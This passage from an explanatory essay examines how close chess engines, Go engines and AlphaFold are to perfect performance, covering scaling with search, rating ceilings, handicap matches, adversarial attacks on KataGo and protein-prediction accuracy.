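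The tables also help less when the engine has more time. Jouni (2020), in *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*, gives a gain of about 20 points for Stockfish at the time in very fast games and about 10 in slower ones. The six-piece tables take up 149 gigabytes, and the engine could make up half of their benefit by searching for longer.

In practice, the best engine has almost no room to improve in six-piece endings. But a full board has 32 pieces, and an engine that plays the simplest positions almost perfectly may not do the same in the hardest ones.

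### What more thinking time gains

A chess engine that played perfectly would gain nothing from extra thinking time, so the gain from doubling an engine's time is a rough sign of how much its search still misses.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, with progressively smaller searches. The engine rated about 3300 when it searched 17.5 million positions per move, and about 1900 after that number had been halved twelve times. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, the fourth by 35 and the last, from 8,500 positions to 4,300, by 335. The individual figures are rough, since the comparison between the largest searches used only 100 games, but the gain from doubling the search clearly shrinks as the search grows.

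In very fast games, extra time is worth much more. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces measurements by the Stockfish project in which making the program 1% faster gained 2.10 points when each side had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. With six times as long, the gain fell to 1.43 points. Doubling the speed takes about 70 successive steps of 1%, so at those rates a doubling would be worth roughly 146 points in the faster games and 100 in the slower ones. A direct test gave a similar figure for the faster games. Eight processor threads beat one by 327 points, and one thread with eight times as long beat the eight threads by another 66, so each of the three doublings of time was worth about 131 points on average. The eight threads did worse than the longer search because an engine wastes some work when it divides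 a search among processors.

A series of 35,750 games in 2021 repeated the exercise for engines of very different strength. Each engine played a copy of itself that had twice as long, and the longer-thinking copy gained the following number of Elo points:

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
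| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Stronger engines gained less. The rise from 15 to 24 in Stockfish 14's row is probably noise. In the first column, 84% of Stockfish 14's games were draws, against 39% of Fruit's, which makes it harder to conclude from the scores that Stockfish 14 had almost reached the ceiling.

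Stockfish with doubled thinking time scored 55.4% with 84.1% draws, so it must have won about 13.4% of its games and lost about 2.5%. It therefore won 84% of the decisive games, compared with 78% for Fruit. Doubling the time gave Stockfish at least as clear an advantage in decisive games, but there were far fewer of them, and a high draw rate narrows the gap between the two versions' ratings.

### What the draws show

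Nearly all experts believe that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. If they are right, every won game from that position contains at least one losing mistake. When Stockfish 14 played itself with eight seconds a move for one side and sixteen for the other, 10.8% of the games had a winner. If the opening positions were also draws with perfect play, at least that share of the games contained a losing mistake. The true share is probably higher, because two mistakes can cancel out and leave a draw.

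In many matches between top engines, 80% to 90% of games are draws. This may be because the engines rarely make mistakes, or because a player can fall well behind in chess before the position is lost. Both may be true, and the explanations are hard to separate by counting results.

Engine developers avoid the problem by starting from positions in which one side already has an advantage, close to the border between a draw and a win. To keep the test fair, each pair of engines plays the position twice, swapping colours. Uski's 50,000 games used such openings, and only 45% were draws. Progress is easy to see in such tests. The Stockfish developers report that version 17.1 gained up to 20 Elo points on its predecessor and won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost.

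The room for improvement in chess depends on the starting position. A better player has trouble turning its skill into wins from the normal starting position, but the same difference in skill decides many more games from a difficult position that is barely winning or barely drawn.

### Estimating a perfect player's rating

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, has an argument that doesn't require knowing what perfect play looks like. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of notes from his University at Buffalo seminar, starts by defining a strategy as "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent. An engine could do this by drawing half its games and losing the rest.

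Suppose that an engine with rating R is top-class. Then no opponent, however good, can average more than 75% against it. The Elo formula turns a score into a difference in rating, and if the engine is sure of a share p of the points, the opponent's lead can be at most

400 × log₁₀((1 − p) / p).

For p = 0.25, the fraction is 3, its logarithm is 0.477 and the greatest possible lead is 191 points, which Regan rounds to 200. He thinks it plausible that the best current engines are top-class on ordinary hardware when each side has two hours plus 30 seconds a move. If Stockfish 17 is top-class under those conditions, no player can rate above the 3800s. He gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

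The engine has to vary its moves at random for this to work. Otherwise, an opponent who could predict its replies could search for one winning game and keep repeating it. Small random choices prevent that, although they may occasionally make the engine choose a slightly worse move.

Everything then depends on the guaranteed score:

| Engine's guaranteed score | Greatest possible lead over it |
|---|---|
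| 40% | 70 points |
| 25% | 191 points |
| 10% | 382 points |
| 1% | 798 points |

No one has proved that any engine is certain to score at least 25% against every opponent. The 2021 games give some support, since Stockfish 14 at one second a move still scored 33% against a copy with sixteen times as long. However, a copy has the same blind spots, and extra time may never reveal them. A perfect player would have none, and an opponent built to exploit them could do better still. Regan's premise can at least be tested, because if any later engine scored clearly above 75% against Stockfish 17 under his conditions, Stockfish 17 would not be top-class.

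Other estimates of the rating of perfect play extend a trend. Strong engines draw with each other more often than weak ones, so one can plot the draw rate against the rating and extend the line until it reaches 100%. In *Perfect play*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Tsvetkov thought this hopeless and bet that perfect play was far above 6000, because engine programmers still had so much to improve. Another contributor had tried it, using only opponents within 20 points of each other, and got 4400. Kai Laskos had instead added up the shrinking gains from longer thinking and got 4450. Jeremy Rutman extrapolated from both human and engine results and got 5237.

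Each extrapolation depends on which games go into it. Norm Pollock pointed out in the thread that related engines tend to evaluate positions similarly and therefore draw more often. Laskos suspected that many of the strongest engines were related, which would raise the draw rate at the top and make the estimated ceiling too low. The openings also matter, because a trend fitted to games from unbalanced positions would start from a much lower draw rate and might reach 100% at a very different rating, or never.

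The reasoning also has a gap. If chess is a draw, two perfect players will draw every game, but so could two players who make small errors that neither is good enough to exploit. The rating at which equal players stop beating each other might therefore be well below the rating of perfect play.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess publisher ChessBase, argues that a player rated about 4000 can always steer the game to a draw, so nobody will ever rate higher. His reasoning shows that there must be a highest level of play, but the number 4000 is his own estimate. Most of the article is a conversation in which he asks ChatGPT to guess his view. One reader recalled calculating a limit of 3700 to 3800 around 2010 from the way draws increased with rating and time.

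Extrapolating from search depth gives the highest estimates. In one experiment, an engine gained about 66 Elo points for each extra ply. Extending that gain from a rating of 2894 at 20 plies to 80 plies, about the length of a typical human game, gives a rating of 6872. Extending it to 128 plies, about the length of a game between engines, gives 10,054. Both estimates assume that the gain stays constant far beyond the depths the experiment measured, but the tests of thinking time show the gain shrinking.

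A similar projection from 1990 was too high. Regan recalls that the builders of Deep Thought expected a rating of about 3400 from a search of 14 or 15 plies with deeper extensions. Its successor, Deep Blue, searched about 13 plies and was rated roughly 2700 to 2750 on a later chart. A rival group had warned that deeper search without better chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue's result fell between the two forecasts, since it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but played well below 3400.

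Diminishing returns can also lead to an estimate of the limit that is too low, because a curve can look flat when one design has stopped improving, even if stronger play is still possible. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread, Laskos guessed in 2016 that the engine Komodo would stop gaining from extra time at a rating of around 3700 to 3800. That estimate was for Komodo's search with the evaluation function it had then. A better evaluation function changes the curve, as the neural network did for Stockfish.

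Regan has tried to measure the quality of moves directly by comparing players' moves with those an engine prefers. He plots players' average error against their ratings and finds the rating at which the error would be zero. For human games from the second half of 2024, a straight-line fit puts that rating at 3193, hundreds of points below the best engines. If he instead uses the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, the predicted share reaches 100% at a rating above 5000.

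The University at Buffalo notes attribute the low figure mainly to the engine used to judge the moves. Regan's analysis has limited time and depth, so that engine plays at only about 3100 to 3200. A much better player would sometimes correctly reject the engine's preferred move and be scored lower for it. This limits what the method can measure, so the data cannot show how much stronger play could get. The figure above 5000 has a related problem. Leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so perfect play can't be defined as matching one of them on every move.

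Regan's cap is the most convincing of these methods because it doesn't extrapolate a trend beyond the data. If he is right about the 25%, the best engines are within about 200 points of the ceiling in games from the normal starting position. The high extrapolations would then be wrong by a thousand points or more.

### Why a perfect player has no single rating

All these estimates assume that perfect play has one rating, but Elo measures results against a particular group of opponents. The Stockfish developers warn that ratings from different groups are difficult to compare, especially when one group includes weaker engines of a different kind. They also say that measuring a small difference between top engines usually takes tens of thousands of games.

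Regan's straight line put zero error at a rating of 3193 for classical games with official international ratings, and at more than 4600 for blitz games with Chess.com's own ratings. He estimates that Chess.com ratings run at least 200 points higher and that the faster pace lowers the quality of play by over 600 points. Correcting for both brings 4600 down to about 3800.

A perfect player could produce an even larger discrepancy. Two players can both play perfectly and still earn different ratings, as in nine men's morris. At the start of a chess game, almost every move probably preserves the draw. A tablebase for all 32 pieces would mark those moves as equal, even if one leads to a comfortable position and another to a difficult one.

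A player that consulted this tablebase and chose at random among the drawing moves could never lose from a drawn position. It would waste time in the opening and give up space or pawns until only a few moves still held the draw, and it would then play one of them. But its opponents would have the easier position, so they would rarely make a losing mistake. In the forum thread, Uri Blass predicted that such a player would usually draw with Stockfish for this reason.

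Suppose an engine won two games in every hundred and drew the rest. It would score 51%, which corresponds to a rating 7 points above its opponents. Its rating would be 2607 against grandmasters rated 2600, and 3607 against engines rated 3600. Stockfish would get a much higher rating against the same grandmasters because it wins nearly all its games against humans.

A perfect player that let Stockfish choose among the drawing moves would keep up the pressure and win many more games. A third player could make a move that loses in theory if it knew that its opponent would miss the refutation. That player would not be perfect by the usual definition and could lose to either of the others, but it might have the highest rating against ordinary opponents.

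Elo assumes that rating differences predict the results of every pairing. This works well enough for engines that play in broadly similar ways, but not for a player that picks randomly among drawing moves. Laskos objected that Elo's inventor had meant rating differences to hold across opponents, and that a sensible definition of the perfect player would remove most of the ambiguity.

Regan's cap, too, limits only the rating that anyone can earn by playing the top-class engine. A specialist in beating weak opponents could earn a higher rating by playing them.

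### Playing without a queen

Games at material odds, in which one side starts without some of its pieces, test whether skill can make up for having fewer resources. Sanders predicted that a grandmaster would reliably beat a superhuman engine that began without its queen. The starting position without a queen is almost certainly lost, so the engine would lose to a perfect opponent and can score against a human only when the human makes mistakes.

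Sanders appears to be right about Stockfish. Strong human players can beat it easily when it starts without its queen. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, which works very well in equal positions but poorly in lost ones. If every move loses against the best reply, Stockfish chooses the one it evaluates as least bad, which may lead to a simple position where a human can easily find the winning moves.

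LeelaQueenOdds, an engine from the Leela project, was trained specifically to exploit human weaknesses. Playing without its queen, it wins most of its games, even against strong players who can beat Stockfish at the same odds. Stockfish is reliably the better engine when both sides have all their pieces, but an engine that starts without its queen needs information about which positions people find confusing, and it cannot calculate this from the rules alone. At queen odds, Stockfish is therefore limited by a lack of information about its opponent.

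Sanders's prediction therefore fails, at least as a general rule, against an engine trained for the handicap. The time limit may matter a great deal, because a grandmaster with hours to think will make fewer of the mistakes the engine depends on. In its exhibition matches against grandmasters, Leela Chess Zero started without one of its knights, a piece worth about a third of a queen. Its opponent in a match announced for December 2024 was Awonder Liang, and Joel Benjamin was to play the first such match at the slow pace of classical chess the following month.

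How much a handicap is worth also depends on the strength of the player who receives it. Regan measured how many points human players scored from positions to which Stockfish gave the same evaluation. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as the advantage grows, and the curve is about 60% steeper for players rated around 2600 than for those rated around 1600. A three-pawn advantage was worth as much to the stronger players as an advantage of nearly five pawns was to the weaker ones. Both curves come from games between players of equal strength, so they don't predict results against an engine, but they suggest why a queen should be a safer handicap for a grandmaster than for a club player.

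Skill can make up for lost computing power much more easily than for a lost queen. In the halving experiment, Stockfish 8 still rated 2977, roughly the level of the best human players, with less than a hundredth of its original computation. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years earlier on hardware fifty times faster. Better chess knowledge more than made up for the slower hardware, because most of the old engine's extra computation fell on the flat part of the curve, where more computation adds little strength. A queen's value doesn't level off in this way, because it controls squares throughout the game. A player who loses one can make up the whole difference only through the opponent's errors.

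## Go engines

Draws in chess hide much of the difference between a strong engine and a perfect one, but Go has almost no draws. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White, who moves second, receives a few points in compensation, usually with an extra half-point so that the scores can't be equal. A small improvement in skill can therefore turn a loss into a win rather than a draw.

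Go also has a finely graded handicap. The weaker player takes Black and puts two or more stones on the board before White's first move. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the difference in strength between the players without relying on ratings.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo, Go programs had beaten top-ranked professionals only with a handicap of four or five stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and then challenged Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Jonathan Schaeffer of the checkers project expected Lee to win. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he also expected an easy victory. In March 2016 he lost four games out of five.

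AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, suspected that human games might put a ceiling on programs trained this way. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. They rated it in a tournament against earlier versions, with five seconds a move:

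| Program | Learned from human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | 3,055 |

In longer matches, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training and Master 89–11 after forty.

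Most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee probably came from changes other than dropping the human games. Master, which used human data with essentially the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee and only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. When Silver and colleagues tested the parts of the new design separately, a better type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks that chose moves and judged positions added about 600 more.

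Imitation alone had a low ceiling. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to copy expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Training on human games limited a program that only copied them much more than one that then improved through self-play.

### What professionals changed

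AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go, including several standard corner sequences. It learned ladders, the long zigzag captures that beginners meet early, only late in its training. It also eventually favored corner sequences that nobody had known.

The best-known change to human play is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player puts a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner the opponent has already claimed. The invader gets the corner, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals already played the invasion often, but they thought it was bad early in the game, a judgement the engines corrected. After about 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played it more often than any other corner sequence. A commenter on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* gives early 3-3 invasions as an example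 of how engine openings differ from those of 2015, and adds that people have since adopted the engines' openings.

Professionals still choose a different move from the engine KataGo most of the time. Live in the Future reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches KataGo's first choice in 37.5% of positions, compared with 28.5% for the average professional. His other moves are not all mistakes, since many positions have several moves of nearly equal value.

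### How many stones from perfect play

Go players used to say that a top professional would need three stones to play against God, meaning a perfect player. By this estimate, that handicap is worth about 28 points on a board of 361. White usually gets about 7 points for moving second, so moving first instead of second is worth about 14. Lantz explains in *go lives* that a two-stone handicap gives Black roughly one extra move, so three stones give about two.

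In 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first and won the other two. 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match* reports that he won the last game by 11.5 points and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. If KataGo had had more time, Shin might have needed a larger handicap to make the match even. According to Live in the Future, Shin won by giving up the engine-like style he was known for.

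Other professionals probably need a larger handicap. In the forum thread *Code Name*, a player judged from games against KataGo in 2024 that three or four stones would be fair for an event between professionals and an AI. Another thread, *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, reports that professionals lost two games with five stones and won one with four. One participant suspected that this AI had trained specifically to set traps for humans. Such an engine could give a larger handicap than a perfect player that assumed perfect replies, for the same reason that LeelaQueenOdds can win without a queen when Stockfish can't.

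Shin's result suggests that he is at least about two stones from perfect play, because a perfect player should do no worse than KataGo playing quickly. The old guess of three stones is still plausible. Professionals seem to have judged their distance from perfect play much better than they judged AlphaGo's strength, although a player stronger than KataGo could still show that they were too optimistic.

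The engine's lead looks much smaller when measured by handicap than by rating. Figures in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) put a 2022 version of KataGo at about 5,120 when it searches 4,096 positions a move. The highest human rating on record at the time was 3,877. A player 1,243 points behind should win about one even game in 1,300, yet with a two-stone handicap Shin won a short match against a later version. The engine's small gains on each move add up over an even game, but the extra move that two stones give the human at the start can offset most of them.

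### A weak player that beats KataGo

All these figures measure KataGo against opponents that were trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent only to beat KataGo. This attacker, a much smaller network, played about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best reply. This required running KataGo on chosen positions, but not reading or changing its weights. The attacker played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to beat them.

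"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes two attackers trained to beat the Go engine KataGo. The first won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into ending the game while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained the second attacker against the patched program.

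The second attacker exploits a mistake KataGo makes about large rings of stones. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human amateur would avoid this by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

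This attacker won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million positions, KataGo needs over an hour for each move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, professionals beat those amateurs, KataGo beats the professionals, and the attacker beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. The attacker would be rated about 620 points above KataGo, and far above any human, if its rating were based on its results against KataGo alone.

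Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the plan without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that the team did not run. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent. Other players have since used the method against several other leading engines.

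### How much search and retraining help

More search helps KataGo against the attacker, but slowly. Nearly 2,500 times as much search cut the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. That is a gain of about 460 Elo points for KataGo, or about 135 for each tenfold increase in search. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains 834 points against ordinary engines when its search grows fiftyfold, or about 490 for each tenfold increase. By this rough comparison, extra search is only about a quarter as useful against the attacker. Search adds so little because it has to reach the capture before it can correct the network's evaluation of the ring.

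In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, the retrained network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker started winning again.

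Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more of their own. Each row below gives the win rate of an attacker trained for that particular target:

| Target | Defence | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions | With deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training on rings | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
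| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of training on rings | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of training on rings | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| New engine | Different network design | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

The attackers also differed, and some had more training than others, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that training on rings made KataGo worse. Even so, a year of extra training on rings did not remove the weakness.

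For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version usually beat all the attackers it had met, but the final attacker still won 42% of games with KataGo searching 65,536 positions. The successive attacks look almost the same to people, and anyone who can stop one can probably stop them all. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

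In some cases, this defence worked well when combined with search. Two other attackers won 81% and 91% of their games against the same modified KataGo when it searched 512 positions, but only 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues used the different network design to test an explanation suggested by KataGo's developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail to follow a ring that stretches across it. They trained an engine with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The engine won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games against an attacker that used rings. As it trained, it became both stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the original attacker.

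They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. An engine that learns only from an opponent that plays the way it does may rarely see the positions that would expose its mistakes. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, but they did not test this. In a separate 2024 study, a network that combined both designs did better but still had the weakness. The 2022 result remains a standard example, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites it to show that strong game-playing programs can make serious blunders against opponents that amateurs easily beat.

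### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is its score against the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is its score against whichever opponent does best against it. Go with a half-point can't end in a draw, so one colour always wins under perfect play, and a perfect player that takes each colour equally often scores at least 50% against anyone. KataGo with 4,096 positions of search scored 2.7% against its attacker. KataGo's average strength is far above any human's, but its worst-case strength is far below perfect play and, in ring positions, below an amateur's.

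Regan's estimate of the ceiling in chess assumes that the best engines score at least 25% against every possible opponent. KataGo falls well short of that when it searches 4,096 positions, and nobody could have known this from its rating. The best chess engines may still meet Regan's condition, but testing this would require opponents trained specifically to beat them.

KataGo has the full board position and the rules, so neither physics nor missing information explains its losses to the attacker. Enough search would in principle find the right moves, but a better evaluation would require much less computation, and what the current evaluation misses is simple enough to teach a novice.

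### Does a richer game leave more room above humans?

Yudkowsky expected weaker minds to fall further behind in more complicated domains, and Go is in some ways a richer game than chess. The ratings seem to support him. The World Economic Forum (2017) put AlphaGo Zero about 1,500 points above the best human, Ke Jie, while the best chess program was about 600 points above Magnus Carlsen. But some of the difference between these two gaps comes from the many draws in chess, which keep chess ratings closer together.

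The openings are better evidence, since engines changed human opening play more in Go than in chess. Matt Clancy suggested looking for this as a sign that people had missed more ideas in the richer game. Go engines also seem to have more room to improve. The gain of 834 points from fifty times as much search is nearly 150 per doubling, compared with 15 to 38 for Stockfish 14. The engines searched in different ways and at different speeds, and the Go figure is extrapolated from a measured trend, so only the large difference between the figures is meaningful.

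Comparing board sizes within Go avoids the problem of comparing two different games. The original ring attack won only on boards of 12 × 12 and larger, and the later ones needed at least 11 × 11. KataGo's developer considers 8 × 8 Go "tentatively" solved. With the same rules and the same engine, a larger board left more room for serious mistakes. This is evidence about how far the engine is from perfect play, but it doesn't show that humans fall further behind the engine as the board grows.

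Pelrine's wins also complicate Yudkowsky's argument, because a game with more possible positions gives a weaker player more places to find a stronger player's mistakes. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the mistake Pelrine used, though people had studied KataGo since 2019. Finding it took a program that played a million games, and only then could a human use it.

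## The structure of single proteins

Go and chess programs can generate their own training data by playing against themselves. Proteins fold according to known physical laws, but simulating the folding is so slow that the best prediction programs rely on data about other proteins instead.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the cell. A prediction program takes the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, and predicts where the atoms end up. Researchers can also determine the atoms' positions by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal out of many copies of the protein, fire X-rays at it, calculate a map of where the electrons are and fit a model of the atoms into the map. They then deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

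### Scoring a predicted shape

Structural biologists measure distances in ångströms (Å). One ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, and neighbouring amino acids, called residues, sit about 3.8 Å apart along the chain. To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the experimental structure and measure the distance between each residue's predicted and experimental positions, usually using one carbon atom in the chain's backbone.

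The most widely quoted score is GDT_TS. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it as the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their proper place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å, the prediction scores about 81. Errors smaller than 1 Å cost nothing, so a prediction that misplaces every residue by 0.9 Å still scores 100.

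Another common measure, the TM-score, runs from 0 to 1. For a protein of L residues it is

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²),

where dᵢ is the error of residue i and d₀ is a distance that grows with the length of the protein. For 150 residues, d₀ is about 4.6 Å, and a residue misplaced by that much earns half a mark. A score above 0.5 means that the prediction has the right fold, or overall arrangement of the chain, though many details may still be wrong.

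### Why AlphaFold does not simulate folding

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that the enzyme ribonuclease refolds by itself after being unfolded. This led to the thermodynamic hypothesis, which holds that a protein's sequence determines its natural shape, and that this shape has the lowest free energy. If the hypothesis is right, the sequence and the laws of physics provide all the information needed to predict the shape.

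The obvious way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate every atom until the chain folds. But atoms vibrate so quickly that the simulation has to advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Even small proteins can take around a millisecond to fold, which comes to 500 billion steps, and each step requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes either purpose-built computers or months on graphics processors. Prediction by simulation is therefore limited by search.

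DeepMind's AlphaFold gets around it by using the results of evolution, which has tested enormous numbers of protein sequences, and of decades of experiments to determine protein structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes the second version, AlphaFold 2, which works roughly as follows.

The program first searches databases for sequences related to that of the protein whose structure it has to predict, usually from other species. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the protein. It can also use the known structures of related proteins as templates.

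The alignment contains clues about which residues touch. Suppose residues 12 and 47 are far apart along the chain but next to each other in the folded protein, and have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two residues repel and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that reverses the other charge can repair the damage. Over millions of years, columns 12 and 47 of the alignment therefore tend to change together, and a program that detects this can infer that the two residues are close.

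AlphaFold's neural network turns these clues into a second table, where each entry represents how a pair of residues lie relative to each other in space. It passes information back and forth between the tables many times. It also compares pairs that share a residue. If residue A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart, and the network has learned to adjust its estimates to fit geometric constraints like this.

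The last part of the network treats each residue as a rigid piece, gives it a position and orientation in space, and adds the atoms that branch off the backbone. The program feeds the result back through the network a few times. It also estimates its accuracy at each residue on a scale of 0 to 100. DeepMind trained the network to predict structures in the Protein Data Bank, adjusting it to reduce the errors.

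AlphaFold never follows the chain as it folds. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment early on, to find roughly the right shape, and depends on it much less when refining the details. The network may also have learned some physics. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that AlphaFold predicts a small fraction of natural proteins well without any alignment, which suggests that it has learned general rules about how chains fold. Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical, and write that nobody has shown that such programs learn the physics of folding.

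### When a protein has few known relatives

A rough calculation shows why the number of sequences matters. If every position carried a positive or negative charge at random, two unrelated positions would have opposite charges in all n sequences with a probability of 1/2ⁿ. A protein of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs of positions. With four sequences, about 1,240 of those pairs would show this pattern by chance and hide the real contacts. With 30 sequences, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.00002.

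Real alignments are less informative than this because related sequences share ancestors and often barely differ. Researchers therefore count the effective number of sequences, Neff. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* gives each sequence a weight of one divided by the number of sequences, itself included, that are at least 80% identical to it. It then divides the sum of the weights by the square root of the protein's length. The weights of ninety near-copies and ten distinct sequences add up to 11, so Neff is 1.1 for a protein of 100 residues.

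Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences at a typical position. Above about 100, extra sequences bring only small gains. Results from later tests seem to conflict on how much the number of sequences matters. *Improving AlphaFold2-based protein tertiary structure prediction with MULTICOM in CASP15* reports a correlation of 0.84 between GDT_TS, a measure of accuracy, and the logarithm of Neff, the effective number of sequences in the alignment, for single-chain proteins tested in 2022. But *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that AlphaFold 2's accuracy in a 2020 test was almost completely independent of Neff.

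The threshold may explain much of the disagreement, because a set of proteins that nearly all have deep alignments will show almost no effect, while a set with many shallow ones will show a strong effect. The 2022 figure also comes from AlphaFold's default settings, and it falls to 0.49 when parts of protein complexes are included, because a protein's partners help shape it.

Proteins with the fewest known relatives may be hard to predict for other reasons, so a correlation can't prove that missing sequences cause the errors. Viral proteins, for example, often have shallow alignments, but many also take their shape only when several copies bind together. A better test keeps the protein the same and changes the data. In a 2024 experiment, several research groups made one prediction from a standard alignment and another from an alignment they built themselves. Some did better with their own,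 but Yuan and colleagues caution that too few groups took part to support a strong conclusion.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 general-purpose coding agents could predict protein structures within a fixed time and without specialised neural networks. The best agent averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 (2024) on proteins with a closely related known structure, but scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also reports that predicting complete structures is a clear weakness of models that do well on most other protein tasks.

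For AlphaFold and these agents, missing sequences act as an information limit, because finding new relatives helps much more than doing more computing on the same shallow alignment. If the thermodynamic hypothesis holds, a computer with unlimited power could simulate the folding from the protein's sequence alone, so the lack of relatives would be a search limit instead. The simulation would also need an accurate enough formula for the forces between atoms. Zheng and colleagues found that the energy calculations available to the agents were barely better than guessing at picking the better of two attempts.

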